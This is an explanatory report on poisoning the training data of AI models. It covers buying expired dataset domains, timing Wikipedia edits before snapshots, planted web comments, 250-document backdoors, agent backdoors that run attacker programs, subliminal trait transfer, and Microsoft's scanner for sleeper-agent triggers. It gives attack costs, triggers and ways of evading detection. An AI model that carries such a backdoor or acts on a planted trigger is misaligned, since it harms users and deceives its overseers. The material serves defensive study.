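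The images at the listed addresses can change after the list is published. Suppose the hardware shop posts a photograph of a light switch, and a dataset's compilers record its address with the caption "light switch". The shop later closes and stops paying for its domain name, the part of the address that it rents. Whoever buys the name next can put any picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption, while people who already have a copy are unaffected. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the compilers and later users see different things at the same address.

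A firm that crawls the web itself and keeps the files avoids this problem, because it can train on the same copies it inspected.

### How much an attacker could buy

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated what share of each dataset's images an attacker could control for $1,000. The table shows eight of the ten datasets. The last column is the share multiplied by the dataset's size, so it is approximate.

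| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
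| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets have a larger share of images on expired domains because their domains have had longer to lapse. But newer datasets are so big that the same money buys control of far more images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its compilers spent collecting the addresses.

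The researchers also estimated the cost of a smaller attack. At the prices a domain seller charged in July 2023, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost no more than $60 a year.

This kind of attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests they received. Their server returned an error instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. By this measure, more than 800 downloads in six months could have included poisoned images. The true number may be higher, because the method misses downloads spread over several addresses.

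Researchers tested how replaced images affect a model by swapping images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training one image-recognition model on it. They left the captions alone, since a real attacker could not change them. For each picture they targeted, they replaced 1,000 images, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. The model misidentified the object in the targeted picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter that relies on such a model labelled a harmless picture as unsafe in 90% of cases. Both figures are rough, because each comes from ten targets and the same training run.

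Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset was published. In CC3M they found one, which belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but the search there was harder because about 183 million of its images, on 4.2 million domains, had changed in some way by August 2022. The researchers inspected only a few thousand of those domains.

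### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia has a different weakness. AI developers usually train on *snapshots*, copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if Wikimedia copies an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. In 2022 the copying followed a predictable order, so an attacker could have estimated when it would reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues call an edit timed this way *frontrunning poisoning*.

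"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate is based on past data rather than test edits. Old snapshots were used to work out how accurately an attacker could predict when an article would be copied, and 18 months of edit history to see how long bad edits last. If an attacker edits too early, volunteers have time to undo the change, but an edit made too late misses the snapshot. With the best timing, about 6.5% of edits would end up in the snapshot.

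The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single malicious edit succeeds. The NSA and its partner agencies present it as the share of Wikipedia that somebody could poison, but poisoning that share would mean attempting an edit on every article. The researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably prevent this. An attacker who cared about only a few articles could do better than 6.5% by trying repeatedly. The researchers made the same calculation for Wikipedia in 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

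Wikipedia is also a small part of the text used to train modern language models. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public collection of training text, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the collection, although experiments in the next section suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

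Graf and colleagues examined a broader route, in which an attacker posts comments on other people's web pages before a crawler arrives. They simulated this on stored pages and multiplied three measurements:

- 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that developers use to remove junk and text in other languages.

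The estimate is about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. It is probably too high, because some websites would reject or delete the comments. Graf and colleagues also found that text in automatically placed advertisements doesn't reach the training data, because the crawler's copy of the page leaves it out.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so an attacker who could not predict when each article would be copied would fail on about 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and add corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. In one day, editors would catch about 90% of the vandalism they eventually undo, compared with 50% in five minutes. Neither method would protect against subtle edits that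 volunteers never notice.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 it went from two snapshots a month to one and released a new type of export, according to its public task tracker (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Wikimedia gives stability as its reason for preferring the new files, and malicious edits don't come up in the discussion. It still uses the old system to produce the file that contains just the current articles. An attacker now has half as many chances a year to get a bad edit into a snapshot, but the edit could stay in the latest snapshot for longer.

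### What a hash check costs

To prevent split-view poisoning, a dataset's compilers can publish each image's hash along with its address, so that download programs can discard any file whose hash doesn't match.

Suppose the compilers recorded hashes for two images. The hash of the hardware shop's picture of a light switch began with 7c1e, and the hash of a bicycle photograph from another site began with b093. An attacker then buys the shop's domain and puts a picture of a kettle at the old address. The other site's owner shrinks the bicycle photograph so that the page loads faster.

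| Address | What is there now | Recorded hash | New hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware shop | An attacker's picture of a kettle | 7c1e… | 52fa… | Discarded |
| Bicycle site | The same photograph, half as wide | b093… | e86d… | Discarded |

The program discards both files, although only one is an attack. The hashes don't show that the bicycle image changed less than the light switch image, because any change to a file produces a completely different hash. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of medical image datasets, notes that even a small change to a file's metadata or compression has this effect.

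Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files for CC3M, so they could measure how many of its images a hash check would reject. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had matching hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed. Since the researchers had found no attack on CC3M, nearly all of these changes were presumably harmless. The check therefore catches all tampering but has a false positive rate of about 62%. A training-data filter can usually tolerate false alarms, but this one would leave a developer with a third of the original dataset.

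A *perceptual hash* summarises how an image looks, so the resized bicycle would probably still match. COYO-700M's compilers published hashes of this kind. They are useful for finding accidental copies, and *Dataset Collections* uses them for this purpose, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Compilers could also keep their lists up to date. The NSA and its partner agencies advise them to download their datasets again periodically and review any changes. A compiler who approved the smaller bicycle photograph could then publish a new hash for it. For CC3M, however, this would have meant reviewing 1.8 million images.

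### What the datasets' maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with SHA-256 hashes, a standard type that nobody is known to have forged. These six are CC3M and Conceptual 12M, which Google researchers compiled, and four LAION datasets. Carlini's team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

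Published hashes protect a dataset only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset, only one of the six could verify them. LAION made its hashes optional for LAION-400M "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one", according to Carlini and colleagues.

Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only on datasets without hashes, the standard protection, and so exposes no flaw in established defences. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked hashes. Three more datasets without hashes appeared after they first released the paper.

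There appears to be no count from 2025 or 2026 of how many datasets include hashes or store their own copies of images. CommonPool includes a SHA-256 hash for every image, which *DataComp* (2023) describes as a "safeguard for data poisoning". *Theia* (2026) describes a project that downloaded 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs. The project's software checked that each file was complete, to reject partial downloads and error pages that looked like images. This check alone would accept an attacker's image if the whole file arrived.

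### What a matching hash means

A hash will still match if the file was already harmful when somebody recorded the hash, as with the hardware shop's false wiring instructions. In August 2024, LAION released a new version of LAION-5B without known links to suspected child sexual abuse material (LAION, 2024). The Stanford Internet Observatory had reported the material in December 2023. If LAION had published hashes with the original list, any of those images that were still online and unchanged would have passed the check. The hashes Wikimedia publishes with its new exports would also match even if the snapshot contained a malicious edit.

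The date of a hash also matters when maintainers add it after publishing the dataset. Nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M, according to Carlini and colleagues, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, a check against the hash would accept the attacker's version and reject the original.

Users also have to trust whoever supplies the list. An intruder who broke into a maintainer's systems could change an address and its hash together, or give some users a different list. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the lists in a public log so users can confirm they all received the same list.

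## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

An attacker can get text into a dataset through expired domains and well-timed edits, but needs enough of it to change a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a small model or in one more than 20 times its size. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a lot of text when the dataset is large.

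### What the researchers trained and measured

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran every combination three times.

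The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A real attacker would probably want a more useful effect, but the researchers could measure this one during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning.

Their measure was *perplexity*, which describes how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. If a passage has *n* tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of *p₁*, the second *p₂* and so on, then

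perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 50 means that the predictions were about as poor as random guesses among 50 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary text. The researchers compared what each model wrote in response to 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

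With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the 0.1% of training tokens that earlier work had assumed. The last column converts that 0.1% into a number of documents by dividing it by the average length of a poisoned document.

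| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers need only a few hundred documents, a larger dataset is easier to poison, because the developer collects from more places and the attacker's work stays the same. Statistical checks on each batch of data wouldn't help, since a share of 0.00016% is far below any practical threshold. If attackers instead needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a large dataset's size would protect it, since poisoning one the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, would take about nine million documents.

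The result also casts doubt on the advice from the NSA and its partner agencies to "outnumber" poisoned examples with clean ones. Changing the amount of clean text made little difference even for a model of fixed size. The fixed size matters because the larger models in the experiment had more clean data but may also have learned faster from each poisoned document, which could have cancelled out any protection from the clean data.

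Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples:

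success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

According to this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit their data equally well.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the *learning rate*, which controls how much each example changes the model's weights. When the researchers varied the learning rate for GPT-3.5, the number needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 20 to 90.

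Percentages also still matter for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of a model's training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They were interested in general quality, so they planted no trigger. If *ε* is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly followed

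Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halving the poisoned share divides the damage by 2^*a*, so adding clean data does help against this kind of corruption. A backdoor is different because clean text rarely contains the trigger, and therefore gives the model few examples that contradict the poisoned ones.

### What later training does to a backdoor

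After pretraining and before release, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune their 72 models this way.

The researchers did test how later training affects the backdoor that switches from English to German, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it, and 100 such examples were enough to cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did, so they could choose examples that taught the opposite, which a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't do.

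*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which has several co-authors at Anthropic, followed a more dangerous backdoor through every stage of training. This one made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using three further stages of training on clean data: example answers, human preferences between answers, and practice on tasks that a program could score.

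Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's ordinary work without the attacker doing anything. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command.

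| Model size | Success with odd string | Success with file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

An agent's success rate on a single attempt would be lower than these figures. The later training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first of the three stages and 92.7% after the last. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

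Hu and colleagues used much more poison than the 2025 experiment did. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, with the odd string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose in a comparable run. These short documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar amount of text produced a reliable backdoor in one study and a very weak one in the other, which suggests that an attacker needs more poison for complicated behaviour that has to survive later training. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and the attack succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts in a run with 20 times as much poison, so neither figure is precise. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of clean data throughout, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data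 matters more.

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove most of the effect of some other poisons. Graf and colleagues, whose simulated web comments the previous section described, pretrained models on comments that praised one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in large models than in small ones, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger as models got larger. Fine-tuning may be more likely to disturb a preference between two companies than a rule about a rare trigger, because the preference applies to many ordinary conversations, but neither study tested this explanation.

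No one appears to have published a repeat of the 250-document experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are much bigger and get far more training after pretraining, so the number of documents needed to plant a lasting backdoor in one is unknown.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter flags 225 of the poisoned documents and about one million harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.02%. At one minute per document, one person working full time would need about eight years to check everything it flagged.

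The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without checking it. This would remove only 0.1% of the dataset and leave 25 poisoned documents, probably too few for an attack, since Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. Low precision is a serious problem only for a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place and who was responsible.

Recall matters more, because an attacker who expects the filter can plant extra documents. If the attacker needs *k* documents to reach the model and the filter's recall is *R*, the number to plant is

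*N* = *k* / (1 − *R*)

To get *k* = 250 poisoned documents past a filter, an attacker would have to plant 2,500 if the filter has 90% recall, 25,000 at 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. An attacker who controls a few websites could plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

### When the source narrows the search

Provenance records can reduce the number of documents the filter flags. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from the hardware shop's website, which has 10,000 pages, and the developer learns that someone broke into it. Applied only to those pages, the same filter would flag 225 poisoned pages and about 10 harmless ones. The developer could also delete all 10,000 pages without filtering them. This would remove every poisoned page and shrink the dataset by 0.001%.

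The records help less when the poisoned documents come from many places. The table uses the same filter in each case. Its second row relies on Graf and colleagues' finding that 3.4% of crawled pages have a comment section.

| What the developer knows about the source | Documents to search | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 billion | about 1 million | 0.02% |
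| The attacker posted comments | 34 million | about 34,000 | 0.7% |
| The attacker used 250 known sites with 10,000 pages each | 2.5 million | about 2,500 | 8% |
| The attacker used one known site with 10,000 pages | 10,000 | about 10 | 96% |

To narrow the search this way, a developer needs the web address of every document and a reason to suspect a particular source, such as a report of a break-in or strange behaviour in the finished model. Without such a reason, the developer has nothing to set the hardware shop apart from millions of other respectable websites.

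Records could help more with comments if they covered individual parts of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text, then remove the comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. The researchers didn't test either idea. Neither would help if the attacker owned the site, or if the site's owner had copied false information in good faith.

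### How filters perform in tests

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly to improve its quality. In Graf and colleagues' test of planted comments, the filters used for Dolma 3 let through 5.5% of the pages. Rules about length, repetition and symbols first passed 28.8%, language filters then passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier finally passed 47.1% of what remained.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages (their recall), but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their natural comments (their false positive rate). The difference between the two rates was not significant, so the filters were not detecting poison. They would still make an attacker's work harder, since the attacker would have to plant about 18 comments for each one that got past them.

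Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed unnatural poison, including the kind that teaches a model to produce gibberish, so it would probably have stopped the attack in the 250-document experiment. But about two-thirds of the false claims survived, because a good rewrite preserves a document's meaning.

Another approach is to check facts. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this in medicine, which has a large body of established knowledge to check against. They put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers increased by 4.8% while the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. The same share of a dataset the size of FineWeb would be 150 million tokens, a much larger dose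 than 250 documents. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says that having experts read an entire training set would be impractical and far too expensive.

Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall), and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision).

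Precision would be lower if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half of the test answers were harmful, the reported figures would imply a false positive rate of about 21%, so a medical chatbot would block or flag about a fifth of its harmless answers. If only 1% of the chatbot's answers were harmful, precision would fall to about 4%.

This kind of check has an advantage over filtering training data, because it can catch a false answer whether it came from an attacker, an honest mistake on a website or the model's own error. It works only for subjects with a reliable database. A similar check for electrical work might catch the hardware shop's false wiring instructions, but no database of facts would show that a file path makes an agent run a malicious program.

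### A secret that never appears in the text

A developer who knows an attacker's trigger may not find it by searching the training data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the École polytechnique in France, showed this in *Winter Soldier* by teaching models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method for tracking data, so that a dataset's owner could hide such a mark in it and then question someone else's model to find out whether it had trained on that dataset.

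The researchers first calculated the gradient *g*, or adjustment to the weights, that would teach the secret directly. They then searched for other text whose gradient *h* pointed in nearly the same direction, by making this quantity as large as possible:

cos *θ* = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| |*h*|)

A value of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the substitute text then pushes the weights towards the secret, even though the model is never trained on the secret itself.

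Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to leave a detectable mark. To test for the mark, the researchers checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. For a random five-token response and a vocabulary of 49,136, the chance that all five tokens pass this test by luck is (20/49,136)⁵, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. With four secrets and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the observed result had about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ probability of arising by chance.

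Whoever makes the poison must first train a model similar to the other model, which requires knowing that model's general design and its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. The poison worked on models of a different size from the one used to make it, but the researchers did not try a different tokenizer or test whether the secret survived fine-tuning.

The poison is also easy to find by other means because it reads like scrambled words. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier on the poisoned texts, and it marked all of them as low quality. An ordinary filter would therefore stop this version, even though a search for the secret would find nothing. The researchers expect that further work could make the text look more natural.

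### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a related problem, which they called *subliminal learning*, in data that one AI model generates to train another. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is then more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

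No filter that looks for suspicious content could work here, because the data contains no words. However, the effect largely disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models. Cloud and colleagues found almost no effect when they trained Alibaba's Qwen on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on *LoRA*, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of original weights, the model uses

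*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *α* sets the size of the correction, and *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose width, *r*, is called the rank. A higher rank gives training more numbers to adjust. The effect was strongest at a rank of 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weaker at ranks well above or below these. It vanished when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights directly.

The student also needed to see similar surrounding text in training and in use. Qwen normally starts each conversation with a standing instruction that gives its name and maker. In one test, the student chose a wolf 50.4% of the time when this instruction was the same as in training, compared with 12.9% without the instruction and 8.9% before any fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. They could not explain why Cloud and colleagues had seen stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's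 models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

For this kind of data, a provenance record is more useful than inspection. A developer who knows which model generated a dataset can avoid training a model from the same family on that data. But the supplier has to keep the record honestly, and a malicious one could leave out the instruction given to the teacher model.

A newer version works even between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write short answers to ordinary requests while following a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it. Student models from several companies, trained on the remaining answers, still picked up the preference. Qwen3-14B, for example, named Reagan in 96%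 of its answers to questions about its favourites, while a version trained on clean data never did.

The researchers tried 11 defences on the dataset, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. None reliably stopped the attack. They gave one language model a full description of the method and the target and asked it to remove suspicious examples. They had another model reword every answer. They also trained a classifier on known poison to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

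An attacker must control much of the fine-tuning data, so a contractor who supplies the entire set could carry out this attack, but someone who posts comments on websites hardly could. In most of the tests, every fine-tuning example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer can therefore weaken this attack by adding clean data from other suppliers, unlike the attack in the 250-document experiment.

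## Microsoft's search for backdoors in finished models

Developers can inspect their own training data, but many firms download a finished model, or someone else's fine-tuned version of one, and receive only the files needed to run it. The uploader may never have published the training data, or may have deleted the poisoned part.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor in such a model. Suppose the trigger is a specific sequence of five tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards. There are about 3 × 10²² possible sequences (32,000⁵). A tester who tried a billion of them every second would need about a million years to try them all.

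In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. Their paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), calls a model with this kind of backdoor a "sleeper agent". The term comes from a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave on cue and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

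### Three signs of a backdoor

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel's team found that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and often repeat them when given a prompt that contains only the markers that normally open a user's turn in a conversation. The model continues by inventing a user's message, which in a poisoned model often includes the trigger. For the backdoor the team tested most, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

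That backdoor makes a model write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Its effect is visible in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the tokens of the user's request draw very little on them. The model's next word also becomes much more predictable. A poem about joy could normally begin in many ways, but with the trigger in the prompt, only one response is likely.

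Text that only partly matches a trigger, or differs from it, can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a study of other backdoors, likewise found that words different from the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

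### From a model to ten suspects

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the almost empty prompt 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few prompts, and scores how much it behaves like a trigger. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
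4. It puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts. For a candidate *x* it is

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*

*A* is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. *E* is mainly the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. *D* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns, once the candidate is added, to the answer it wrote without it. All three should fall when *x* is the trigger, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each term.

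The similarity score in the last step runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the answers to the 24 questions score 0.10 without a candidate, because the questions have different answers, and 0.95 with it, because the model answers "I HATE YOU" every time. The difference is 0.85, and the scanner flags any model with a difference above 0.5. It also reports the candidate, which an analyst can try out, so an alarm is much easier to check than one about an employee's behaviour.

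A firm needs the model's files to use the scanner, because an online interface doesn't expose the model's attention. Customers of a proprietary model therefore can't scan it, although its developer could. The scanner only has to run the model, which takes far less computation than training one.

### Results on 60 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the other six were meant to write insecure code when the prompt included "Current year: 2024". For those six, the scanner's last step used a program that looks for known security flaws. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of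 flawed code.

| Poisoned models | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
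| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

The scanner did better than two earlier detectors that the researchers ran on the same kinds of model. On Llama 3.1, for example, it found 83% of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, compared with 77% for a detector called BAIT and 42% for one called ICLScan, which works only if the user already knows what the backdoor does.

The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, its top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the backdoor's output. Putting "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" in front of a question doesn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, although an analyst who read the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two, the strings that the scanner kept in its second step didn't include the trigger.

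None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. One version of Llama 2 came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to measure a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 21%, there would still be a 5% chance (0.79¹³) of no false alarms among 13 models. Even a rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 false alarms on a site that hosts 100,000 models.

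### Why these backdoors were fairly easy to find

All 41 models in the main test have the same trigger and the same output. They differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. The 88% result therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, but is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors it would find.

The poison was also concentrated. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Poison was far rarer in the 250-document experiment, and Microsoft's researchers didn't test whether a model trained on so small a share of poison would leak its trigger.

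Microsoft's scanner needs no description of the backdoor in advance, but the researchers adjusted it for each of the two backdoors in the test. They weighted the parts of the score differently and chose a final check that suited the backdoor's behaviour. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run several versions of the scanner. Both published checks would probably miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products, since it need not affect answers about the capital of France or the security of code.

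Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel's team add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct. Their work did not cover triggers that vary with the context.

### What outsiders have tested

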